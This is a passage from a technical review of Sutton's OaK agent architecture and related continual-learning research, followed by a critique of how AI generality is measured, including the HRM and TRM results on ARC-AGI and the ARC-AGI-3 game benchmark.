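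Suppose an agent can store only one number, its forecast of tomorrow's temperature. The temperature is 0° every day for half the year and 20° for the other half. The best fixed forecast, 10°, is always wrong by 10°. An agent that moves its forecast halfway towards each day's temperature is wrong by 20° on the first day of a new season, then by 10°, 5° and so on. Over 180 days its average error is about 0.2°. An agent with a calendar and room for two numbers would not need to keep learning, but according to the hypothesis, the real world will always contain more than an agent can store. *The World Is Bigger!* formalises this idea with an agent that is part of its environment and therefore faces such a limit whatever its capacity.

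The argument is convincing as a reason for agents to adapt, but less so as a reason to change their network's weights, because a system can also adapt through its memory, as AdA does. Javed agrees that memory helps but thinks it isn't enough. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing something their brains had relied on for decades. Experiments are needed to find out whether a large enough memory could support a change like that, because the big world hypothesis doesn't answer the question.

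Some commercial systems already benefit from learning after release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it from users' responses every 1.5 to 2 hours. An update trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers keep learning during use, and earned more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Behdin and colleagues also say that continued learning is pointless for a draughts program that already plays perfectly.

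These are narrow tasks with a clear reward. Cursor also pools data from many users before each update, whereas Sutton wants one agent to learn from its own experience as it arrives. The cases show that frequent learning can help, but they don't test his approach.

### From a feature to a plan

An *option* is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the door until you reach it". Options let an agent plan in large steps, just as someone planning a trip thinks about getting to the airport and catching a flight, not about each movement of their legs.

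OaK is supposed to invent its own options. MIT CSAIL, which hosted one of Sutton's lectures, lists five steps. In that lecture Sutton showed a video of a baby exploring toys, and a rattle makes a convenient example:

1. *Create a feature.* A feature is a number that the agent calculates from its experience. One might be high when the rattle is making a noise.
2. *Pose a subtask.* The agent sets itself the problem of making that feature high.
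3. *Learn an option.* By trial and error, it learns to pick up the rattle and shake it, and when to stop.
4. *Learn a model of the option.* It learns what usually follows, including how long the option takes and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. *Plan with the model.* It can now consider "make the rattle sound" as a single step in a longer plan.

Steps 2 to 5 form the STOMP progression (SubTask, Option, Model, Planning). OaK adds feedback from the later steps to the earlier ones. If planning never uses the model of some option, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and its subtask, and tries another feature. Useful options and models could also lead to new features, and those features to further options. This loop would let the agent's concepts grow without a designer. The Alberta Plan also proposes a "keyboard" that combines options like notes in a chord, so an agent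 could pursue two features at once.

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) and NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, summaries of two of Sutton's talks, state two more commitments: every component should learn continually, and every weight should have its own learned step size, which sets how far the weight moves at each correction.

### Subtasks that respect the reward

An agent could set itself endless subtasks, most of them useless. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to choose better ones. Many earlier methods ignored the main task's reward while solving a subtask, for example by looking for the shortest path to a doorway. A *reward-respecting* subtask keeps the original rewards and adds a bonus for stopping where a chosen feature is high.

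The agent estimates the value of a situation *s* by multiplying each feature *x_i(s)* by a weight *w_i* and adding the results. If that estimate is *v̂(s)*, the value of stopping in *s* for the subtask about feature *i* is

$$z_i(s)=\hat v(s)+(\bar w_i-w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

Here *w̄_i*, the bonus weight, is one of the highest values that *w_i* takes over time. Suppose a situation has an estimated value of 0.6, the feature is 1, its current weight is 0.1 and the bonus weight is 0.9. Stopping there is worth 0.6 + (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.4. If the feature is 0, stopping is worth only the estimated value. The option learns to maximise the reward it collects on the way plus this stopping value, and it stops when stopping is worth at least as much as going on.

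The optimism is useful because being in the kitchen is worth a lot to the agent when it is hungry and little when it has just eaten. By practising the route as if the kitchen were valuable, the agent has an option ready for when it is hungry. Without a bonus, the subtask would be the same as the main task.

### Two rooms

The team's first example is a gridworld with two rooms joined by a single gap, called the hallway. The agent starts in one room and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. It loses 1 point for each step it takes in a penalty area in the first room. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best route goes around the penalty area and takes 18 moves. The reward comes on the last move and is discounted 17 times, so the route's value is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

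The researchers chose the hallway as the feature and set its bonus weight to 1. The reward-respecting option learned to go around the penalties to the hallway, while an option trained only to find the shortest path went straight through them. The penalty for even one step in that area is larger than the goal's value at the start, so the best plan from there never uses the shortest path.

To plan, the agent repeatedly picks a square and updates its value:

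$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_o\Big[r(s,o)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,o)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The maximum covers the four single moves and any options. The model supplies *r*, the expected reward along the way, and *p*, the chance of stopping in each square *s′*, already discounted for the time taken. Suppose planning has found that the hallway, six moves from the goal, is worth 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. The option takes 12 moves to get there from the start, with no reward or penalty on the way, so one look-ahead gives the start a value of 0.99¹² × 0.951 ≈ 0.843. With only single moves, planning would have to pass that value back one square at a time.

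Planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single moves alone, but slower with the shortest-path option, perhaps because the agent had to evaluate an extra choice at every square and rarely benefited from it. All three versions eventually found the best policy.

The size of the bonus matters less than one might expect. A bonus weight of 100 made the option take the shortest path even though it incurred penalties, and planning lost its advantage. A weight of 10 produced intermediate routes, and planning was still fast. With a weight of 0.1, planning started fastest and then fell behind.

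Before the comparison began, the agent had learned the option and then learned accurate models by wandering at random for 50,000 steps in a world of 72 squares, or nearly 700 steps per square. The count of planning steps leaves out all this experience. The result therefore shows that a good option reduces the planning needed once the agent has it, but not that inventing and learning the option saves effort overall.

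### Four rooms

The second test had four rooms and four hallways, and moves went in the intended direction two thirds of the time. Sutton and colleagues compared four sets of options: reward-respecting options for the hallways, shortest paths to the same hallways, "eigenoptions" based on the layout of the rooms, and options learned by option-critic, a method that uses the main reward and no subtasks.

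Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest paths, eigenoptions and option-critic. Planning with single moves was slower at first than planning with eigenoptions, but it finished slightly ahead of every other version. The researchers caution that this final lead may mean nothing, because they measured the agent's own estimates, some of which exceeded the highest possible value. Option-critic was also at a disadvantage because it learns only about the squares it usually visits, while the planner drew on squares from all four rooms.

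Options unsurprisingly didn't improve the final result, because in a world this small an agent can keep planning with single moves until it finds the best route. Options should matter most in worlds where planning can never finish, and neither gridworld is one of these.

The experiments also left out the most ambitious parts of OaK. People chose the hallway features and the bonus weights, and gave the agent a separate feature for every square, so it had no perception problem to solve. Each step of STOMP finished before the next began. In a working OaK agent, the steps would run at the same time, and each option would change while the agent was still learning that option's model. The team expected this to be straightforward but to raise some new problems.

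### Networks that lose the ability to learn

An OaK agent built on neural networks would have to train them for its whole life, which standard methods do badly. A network can lose old knowledge when it trains on something new (*catastrophic forgetting*), and it can also lose the ability to learn new things (*loss of plasticity*).

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the effect with a long series of image tasks. In each, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks, networks got up to 88% of new images right. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

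The same thing happened in RL. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk with PPO, the standard method that DreamerV3 had outperformed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, even though its environment had not changed. Most of the units in its network had gone dormant.

The team's remedy is *continual backpropagation*. Ordinary training starts with random weights and then only adjusts them. Continual backpropagation also keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones. It tracks the usefulness *u* of each unit as a running average:

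$$u\leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|$$

where *h* is the unit's output and the *w_k* are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 currently contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it is safe from replacement for a while. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

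With this change, networks kept learning through 5,000 image tasks, and the ant kept improving. In another experiment, a network learned 100 kinds of object, five at a time. With standard training, it ended 5% less accurate than a network retrained from scratch, but continual backpropagation removed the gap.

Dohare and colleagues found loss of plasticity in many kinds of network and with many settings, so the evidence for the problem is strong. The case for continual backpropagation as the remedy is weaker. L2 regularisation, a much older technique that just pulls weights towards zero, also preserved plasticity throughout the 5,000 image tasks, although the paper's abstract states that only methods that keep adding randomness preserve it indefinitely. In the ant experiments, the researchers combined continual backpropagation with some L2 regularisation, because continual backpropagation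 alone was very sensitive to its settings.

These experiments also didn't measure forgetting. The image-pair tests scored performance only on the current pair, and the network learning 100 kinds of object kept seeing the old ones. The experiments didn't include language models either, because training them repeatedly would have cost too much.

### Step sizes and forgetting

Sutton nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure combines new random units with a separate step size for each weight. In the simplest case, each weight changes by

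$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\alpha_i\,(\text{target}-\text{prediction})\,x_i$$

If the error is 2 and two inputs are both 1, a weight with a step size of 0.5 changes by 1, while a weight with a step size of 0.001 changes by only 0.002. The second weight can therefore hold established knowledge while the first adapts. The agent has to learn which weights need large step sizes and which need small ones. A method Sutton published in 1992 raises a weight's step size when successive corrections move the weight in the same direction and lowers it when they cancel out.

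The Alberta Plan makes this its first step, for linear predictors with fixed features, and leaves deep networks for later. Javed thinks a language model could learn new things without forgetting if its developers trained it this way from the start, but not if they added the method to an existing model. This prediction is clear but so far unconfirmed. Both men hope to get a combination working over the next couple of years.

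### Learning from a stream

Most deep RL programs store past experience and train on random samples of it, which evens out the corrections. An agent that learns from a stream uses each experience once, as it arrives, then discards it. Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, found that standard methods failed to learn stably from a stream even after tuning, and called the problem the *stream barrier*.

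One cause is that the same step size can have very different effects in different situations. Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, decide first how far the prediction should move and then calculate the step size that will move it that far:

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta}{\lVert\nabla V\rVert^2}$$

*η* is the share of the error to remove, and ∇*V* measures how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. Suppose the prediction is 10 too low, the sensitivities to two weights are 3 and 4, and *η* is 0.5. Then *α* is 0.5/(3² + 4²) = 0.02. The weights change by 0.6 and 0.8, and the prediction rises by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which is half the error. A fixed step size of 0.1 would have raised it by 25.

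On simulated robots and Atari games, this method often matched programs that store their experience. On a simulated ant, it scored 5,513, compared with 4,898 for the earlier streaming method. Without reward rescaling, the new method still scored 5,423, while the earlier one fell to 558. One group of settings worked for each family of tasks, though the method did better on some tasks with settings chosen specifically for them. Each update also took less than a hundredth of the computation of one in SAC, a standard method that stores experience.

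This is good evidence that learning from a stream is possible on tasks where it used to fail. However, the method calculates its step sizes from a formula instead of learning them. Sharifnassab and colleagues call learned step sizes a natural next step. On real robots, streaming methods have taught an arm to reach and a Roomba to navigate from scratch. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), walking on four legs and handling objects remain harder and less efficient to learn this way.

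### Atari with a real joystick

Before founding their own company, Sutton and Javed worked at Keen Technologies, video game programmer John Carmack's AI company. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built there that watches an Atari screen through a camera and moves a real joystick. The game keeps running while the robot responds, which takes about 165 milliseconds, not counting the time its network needs to choose an action.

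One program with fixed settings learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in five and a half hours each. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The team then moved the trained policies to a second robot of the same design, where the policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept just missing the ball. The team let the program keep learning on the new robot in two games, and its performance improved.

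This supports the case for learning after release, since tiny differences between two machines were enough to spoil a policy. It doesn't test OaK, because the program stored its past experience and had no options or world model. Coded markers on the screen also helped the program by showing it where the game was and when it had earned a reward.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton and Javed left Keen in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. Their long-term target is a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible today because just holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more power than that. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years.

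Javed also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, and thinks large AI companies cannot follow such a path. This resembles Goertzel and Wigmore's defence of unfinished systems, which could equally be used to defend a wrong design. But the Alberta Plan is easier to check than OpenCog was, because researchers can test the predictions behind its early steps separately. For example, they can find out whether learned step sizes reduce forgetting in deep networks without building a complete OaK agent.

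MuZero learns a model and then plans with it, although Sutton says no system does. Javed limits the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered for itself. This narrower claim is more consistent with MuZero, whose model predicts the result of one move at a time. At MIT in May 2026, Sutton said that reliable continual learning doesn't exist yet and called this "the principal reason why I can't show you large scale examples".

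David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, is pursuing a related programme at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Silver and Sutton, argues that agents will come to learn mainly from their own interactions instead of from human data. That argument doesn't depend on OaK's five steps, so success at Ineffable Intelligence would support learning from experience without showing that OaK is the right design for it.

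### Which parts have evidence

| Part of OaK | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Networks that stay able to learn | Tested alone, on images and a simulated ant |
| Learning from a stream | Tested alone, on simulated robots, Atari and a few real robots |
| A learned step size for each weight | Methods exist for simple linear predictors; unproven in large networks |
| Subtask, option, model and planning | Tested together but in sequence, in two gridworlds |
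| Creating features to base subtasks on | Not tested with STOMP, where people chose the features |
| Replacing features and options that don't help planning | Proposed, not tested |
| Every part learning at once | Not tested |

The tests of single parts show some learning breadth, since one group of settings was often used for a whole family of tasks. Sutton cares most about the claim that an agent should keep forming more useful concepts as it gains experience and computing power. That claim depends on the loop from planning back to features, which is the part with no evidence.

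A first test of the loop could run on a small computer. Researchers could put an agent in the four rooms without telling it which squares are hallways, move the goal from time to time, and run all five steps at once. The baseline would be a Dyna agent with the same experience and computation but no options. Unlike the 2022 comparison, this one would account for the experience and computation used to discover the options as well as the benefit of having them.

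## How generality is measured and what can inflate a result

If an agent discovered the hallways in a gridworld by itself, that would support Sutton's design, but it would not show that the agent could learn much else. A broader claim needs a test of generality. Researchers have proposed several such tests, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### The Newell test

Allen Newell listed what an architecture for a human-like mind must be able to do, first in 1980 and again in 1990. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed his lists into twelve criteria, which they called the Newell test. The criteria include working in real time, using vast knowledge, coping with the unexpected, learning, using language and fitting what is known about the brain. Anderson and Lebiere graded both their own ACT-R theory and classical connectionism, a family of fairly simple neural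 networks, on a five-step scale from "best" to "worst".

ACT-R and connectionism tied, with one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst" each. ACT-R got its "best" for real-time performance, and connectionism got its "best" for fit with the brain. Both got their "worst" for explaining how cognition evolved.

The test rewards coverage, so a theory cannot make up for a missing ability by excelling at another. Anderson and Lebiere graded their own theory, though their grades do not look generous. A bigger weakness is that most of the grades depend on whether someone can build a model of each ability within the theory, and these can be separate models built by different people. Anderson and Lebiere recognised that anyone can rig a system to make one particular inference, and that the real challenge is to get all the inferences from one system that nobody prepared for any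 of them. Their grades did not require this, so they are mainly evidence that the theory can be reused to build separate models.

### Averaging over random programs

The Legg-Hutter definition of intelligence adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Legg and Veness turned it into a test that computers can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They create each environment by choosing the bits of a program at random. Any particular short program turns up more often than any particular long one, so simple environments already count for more and the score is a plain average:

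$$\text{AIQ}(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat V_i^{\pi}$$

Here *N* is the number of sampled programs and *V̂_i* is the reward that agent *π* earned in the *i*th program. At each step, the program reads the agent's actions and prints an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Each program runs twice, the second time with all rewards reversed. A program that gives a reward of 40 whatever the agent does therefore adds nothing to the agent's score, because the two runs cancel out. An agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

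Legg and Veness found that the agents ranked roughly as researchers would expect. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracks which action has yielded the best rewards, then several versions of Q-learning. MC-AIXI-CTW scored highest. They searched for the best settings for each agent, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

AIQ rewards learning without any knowledge of the environment, but its environments are short random programs, which rarely contain anything like objects, space or other people. Legg and Veness point out that the choice of programming language also matters, because a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists. They would prefer environments that resemble the real world, but these are much harder to build.

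### New rules and new levels

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and must soon start playing without human help. The AAAI artificial intelligence conference began hosting a competition for such programs in 2005. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, it used Monte Carlo tree search.

This test makes it hard for designers to add knowledge about a particular game. But it rewards search much more than learning, because the program receives complete and correct rules. A program could win every year and still be unable to learn the rules of tic-tac-toe by watching people play.

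Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, tests learning instead. It has 16 simple video games whose levels come from a generator, so an agent can train on some levels and take its test on others. To average over games with different scales, researchers convert each score *R* to

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

where *R*_min is a score that requires almost no skill and *R*_max is the highest score possible, or an estimate of it. OpenAI found that agents trained on a few hundred levels often did much worse on new ones. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. A score from the training levels alone would have hidden this, because an agent can memorise where to jump. But even the new levels belong to a game the agent has already practised, so Procgen measures a narrow kind of generality.

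### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill at any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights, the contribution of each task to his measure is

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

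*Priors* are what the system knew at the start, *experience* is what it learned from training, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the task differs from that training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks. Both start with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.6. Adding priors and experience gives denominators of 0.4 and 0.8, so the first system scores twice as high. Like the Legg-Hutter score, the exact measure is incomputable, but unlike the other tests here, it lowers a system's score for knowledge supplied by its designer.

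Chollet also created a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids in which a rule, such as "keep only the largest shape", turns the first grid into the second. The system has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right, usually with two attempts. The tasks are supposed to need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that an average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks. In ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, roughly 75% of the people who tried a task solved it.

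Unlike Chollet's definition, the ARC score does not adjust for priors or experience. It counts only correct answers, so a system that learned from millions of artificial grids gets the same credit as one that saw only the examples.

### Should breadth replace intelligence?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality directly. They found that the language models with the highest ARC scores were not always the ones that people preferred or that did best on practical tasks. They also think a hidden quality called intelligence adds nothing to an explanation of why a model does well on many tasks. They first define generality as the average performance over a distribution of tasks:

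$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here *f_M(t)* is model *M*'s performance on task *t*, and *Q* determines how often each task comes up. But of two models with the same average, one might fail only on the hardest tasks while the other fails on easy ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot success against difficulty and measure the spread *S* of that curve. Their second measure of generality is 1/*S*, which is high when a model succeeds on the easier tasks and its success rate then drops sharply as difficulty increases.

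The second measure can be misleading on its own. Suppose model A solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, while model B solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond. By the paper's formula, A has a generality of about 3.5 and B about 0.11, so A counts as about 32 times as general even though B can do everything A can and much more. The measure describes how regular a model's successes are, so readers also need to know how difficult its tasks were.

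Their proposal still improves how researchers judge cognitive architectures, because they can check breadth without settling what intelligence is. It also makes the choice of tasks explicit. If researchers draw tasks independently from *Q*, testing four times as many roughly halves the error in the average. Repeating the same ten tasks does not have this effect, because the result still describes only those ten.

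### How results become inflated

People can inflate a result by solving part of the task before the agent starts. ONA's version of Space Invaders reduced the screen to one of three symbols, so ONA's score depended partly on how people had chosen those symbols. A team can also choose tasks that suit its agent. AXIOM's developers designed their own ten games, which fit the agent's assumptions about the world. They need not have meant to mislead, since people naturally develop a system on problems where they expect it to work.

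Tuning can produce an apparent improvement by chance alone. Suppose a team tries ten equally good settings, and random variation gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten will look about 7.7 points better than it really is. If the team does this separately for every task and reports the best scores, the average rises by the same amount. Choosing the settings in advance, or on separate practice tasks, avoids this.

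A weak baseline makes any new system look good. A comparison is particularly uninformative if one system gets more information, more computation or more careful tuning than the other. Even with a fair comparison, researchers can give credit to the wrong part of a system. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. In one task, people learn which sequences of two choices lead to rewards. Other language models predicted human behaviour on this task about as well as Centaur did, although they had no training on it and only looked up information about its structure. Centaur's fit to that task is therefore weak evidence that its special training captured how people think.

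### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A small network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence shows how several of these problems can affect one result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a network with 27 million parameters, called HRM, whose design they based on the brain. It has a fast module for details and a slow module for planning:

$$z_L\leftarrow f_L(z_L,z_H,x)\ \text{ several times, then }\ z_H\leftarrow f_H(z_H,z_L)$$

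Here *x* is the input, *z_L* is the fast module's state and *z_H* is the slow module's state. The network produces its answer from *z_H*. An outer loop passes both states back into the network for another round of refinement. During training, the network learns from its errors after every round.

HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model. HRM's developers called it an advance towards "general-purpose reasoning systems".

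ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, checked the result on 100 hidden tasks and then analysed the system's components. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on the hidden tasks, compared with the 41% ARC Prize reports for the public tasks. With only 100 hidden tasks, the 32% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the drop is not strong evidence that HRM had been overfitted to the public tasks. HRM scored only 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

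The ablations, on the public tasks, were more damaging to the explanation than to the score:

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with a plain transformer of the same size | About 5 points lower |
| Add one round of refinement to a system with none | 13 points higher |
| Increase the number of rounds from one to eight | Doubled |
| Train only on the evaluation tasks' own examples | 31% instead of 41% |
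| Use 30 altered copies of each task instead of up to 1,000 | Within 4% of the maximum |

The transformer came within 5 points of HRM even though ARC Prize had not tuned it and it used less computation. Wang and colleagues' own baseline of the same size had scored only 21%. The much smaller gap in ARC Prize's comparison suggests that the earlier baseline lacked something other than the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a separate analysis with an almost identical title, found that a version with only the fast module, made twice as deep, performed about as well as the original.

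Most of the benefit of refinement came during training. A network trained with 16 rounds of refinement scored over 15 points higher on its first answer, before refining it, than a network trained with one round. Being corrected repeatedly seems to have taught the network to give better first answers.

The fourth row of the table matters most for generality. HRM trained on the example pairs of the same tasks it would later face, though not on the test answers. During the test, it received the new grid and a *puzzle ID*, a label it had learned to associate with the task's rule, but not the example pairs. If task 217 was "keep only the largest shape", HRM learned from the examples during training to apply that rule whenever it received the label 217. It could not attempt a task with a new label without further training.

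This is still learning from a few examples, and ARC's rules allow it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no earlier training, solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a similar way. But HRM gained only about 10 points from training on tasks outside the evaluation set. It could also carry over what it learned from one evaluation task to another, and ARC Prize speculates that training on each task separately would lower the score to about 21%. The altered copies also added the designers' knowledge, because rotating a whole task or swapping its colours teaches the network that such changes don't change the underlying rule.

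### The Tiny Recursive Model and after

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network. TRM keeps one state for its current answer and another for working notes. It updates the notes six times, then the answer, and repeats. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, lists TRM as the winner of the first-place paper award.

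TRM was notable mainly for its small size. It beat several language models on both benchmarks, but a system built on the language model Grok 4 scored higher in the same results table, with 79.6% and 29.4%.

Its results on other puzzles depended on choosing a different network for each. A version without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate distant parts of its input, solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus but none of the large mazes. A version with attention solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes. Each puzzle type also needed its own training, so these results show that the method is reusable, not that one trained network has broad abilities.

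Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a published copy of TRM. The model scored 40% when it solved 1,000 altered versions of each task and took the most common answer, but 29.25% with a single attempt. It scored zero when the puzzle ID was wrong or blank. Its accuracy rose from 38.25% after the first recursion step to 40.5% at the end, so the trained network did little step-by-step reasoning during the test.

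It is less clear whether the two states are necessary. On hard Sudokus, TRM's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9% when Jolicoeur-Martineau merged them. But Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, matched or beat TRM with a single state. Some parts of their state change quickly and others slowly, and the network reads its answer only from the slow parts. They also retrained TRM with a better recipe and thoroughly tuned settings, which raised its Sudoku score to 88.3%, and their model still beat it by 3.8 points. On ARC-AGI-1, their model beat TRM's published score by 5.4 points, but they did not retrain TRM for that comparison.

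A weaker version of HRM's original idea may therefore still hold. Combining fast and slow changes seems to prevent overfitting, but it does not require separate modules for planning and detail. The finding that a tiny network can learn many ARC tasks from very few examples also still holds, and several groups have built on it. However, the claim of general-purpose reasoning does not hold, because these networks depend on labels they have already trained on.

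Refinement may not be as important in other designs. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a language-model system that lost only 0.75 points when its developers removed refinement. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 0.25, so refinement may have contributed nothing. An ablation shows what matters in one system on one test, and researchers have to repeat it on other systems and tests before treating the result as a general principle.

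### The minimum report

ARC Prize could find these problems because the HRM team had released its code. A reader should not need to take a system apart to judge whether it is general. Burnell and colleagues propose private test tasks, independent checks and comparisons with a representative sample of adults working under the same conditions. Together with the cases above, their proposals suggest that a report should give at least the following:

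1. *The claim.* The developers should specify whether they mean reuse, learning breadth or growth with scale. For growth, they need scores at several widely separated amounts of experience, knowledge or computation.
2. *What people supplied.* This includes input symbols, available actions, rewards, rules, worked examples and any altered copies of the training data.
3. *The tasks.* Someone outside the team should choose the final test tasks and keep them hidden. The report should include every task attempted, even those on which the system failed.
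4. *The settings.* Readers need to know how many the team tried, on which tasks, and whether one configuration ran on the whole test.
5. *The cost of learning.* The report should give the experience and computation used for each task, including any training on the test tasks' own examples.
6. *A strong baseline.* A simpler method should receive the same information, a similar amount of computation and equally careful tuning.
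7. *An ablation of the part that gets the credit.* For a language-model agent, this means testing the same model with a minimal harness as well as the full one. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole system, which is right for predicting what it can do, but the score alone cannot separate the model's contribution from the harness's.
8. *The uncertainty.* A score of 40% on 400 tasks has a margin of about 5 points either way, slightly more than TRM's lead over HRM. Comparing two systems task by task can narrow that margin, so the report should include the result for each task as well as the average.

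## Unfamiliar games as a direct comparison: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions. ARC Prize, which also tested HRM's components, designs the games and keeps most of them hidden, so developers cannot pick the ones that suit their system. A small purpose-built network that learned from scratch and some of the largest general-purpose language models have both played games of this kind, which allows a rare comparison between the two approaches. Leading language models scored under 1% when the full benchmark came out in March 2026. By September, one of them was finishing nearly every level in fewer moves than people needed.

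### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The games are turn-based, and depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report, the designers use only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and creatures with goals. They leave out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic rules.

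ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game called ls20. The player moves around a map, puts a symbol through several transformations, and then brings it to an object that it must match. A newcomer must find out what the keys move, what alters the symbol, and that delivering a match ends the level. Random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. For harder levels, ARC Prize's limit on wins by random play was once in 10,000 attempts.

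An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needed compared with people:

$$S=\left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

Here *a* is the agent's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. Thinking and running code do not count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice the baseline number of actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. It scores 1, 0.25 and 0.25 on the first three levels, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%.

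ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives people a score of 100%, but this is not the average person's score. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline also excludes anyone who failed the level, so an agent that beats the baseline is quicker than a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the typical player.

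Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different rules, so practice on the public games should help less than if all the games came from one generator, as AdA's did.

### How StochasticGoose won the preview

ARC Prize held a small competition in summer 2025, with three public games for practice and three hidden ones for the final score. StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, won. Its network has four convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns anywhere on the screen. The network predicts which actions will change the picture. StochasticGoose chooses those actions more often and uses the results to improve its predictions.

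This saves many blind clicks. A click can land on any of 4,096 cells. If only 40 of them respond, a random player needs about 100 clicks to hit one, but a network that has learned what the responsive cells look like needs only a few. In the game vc33, where the player adjusts the volumes of objects until their levels match given heights, StochasticGoose clicked nearly 350 times without result before it learned what was clickable.

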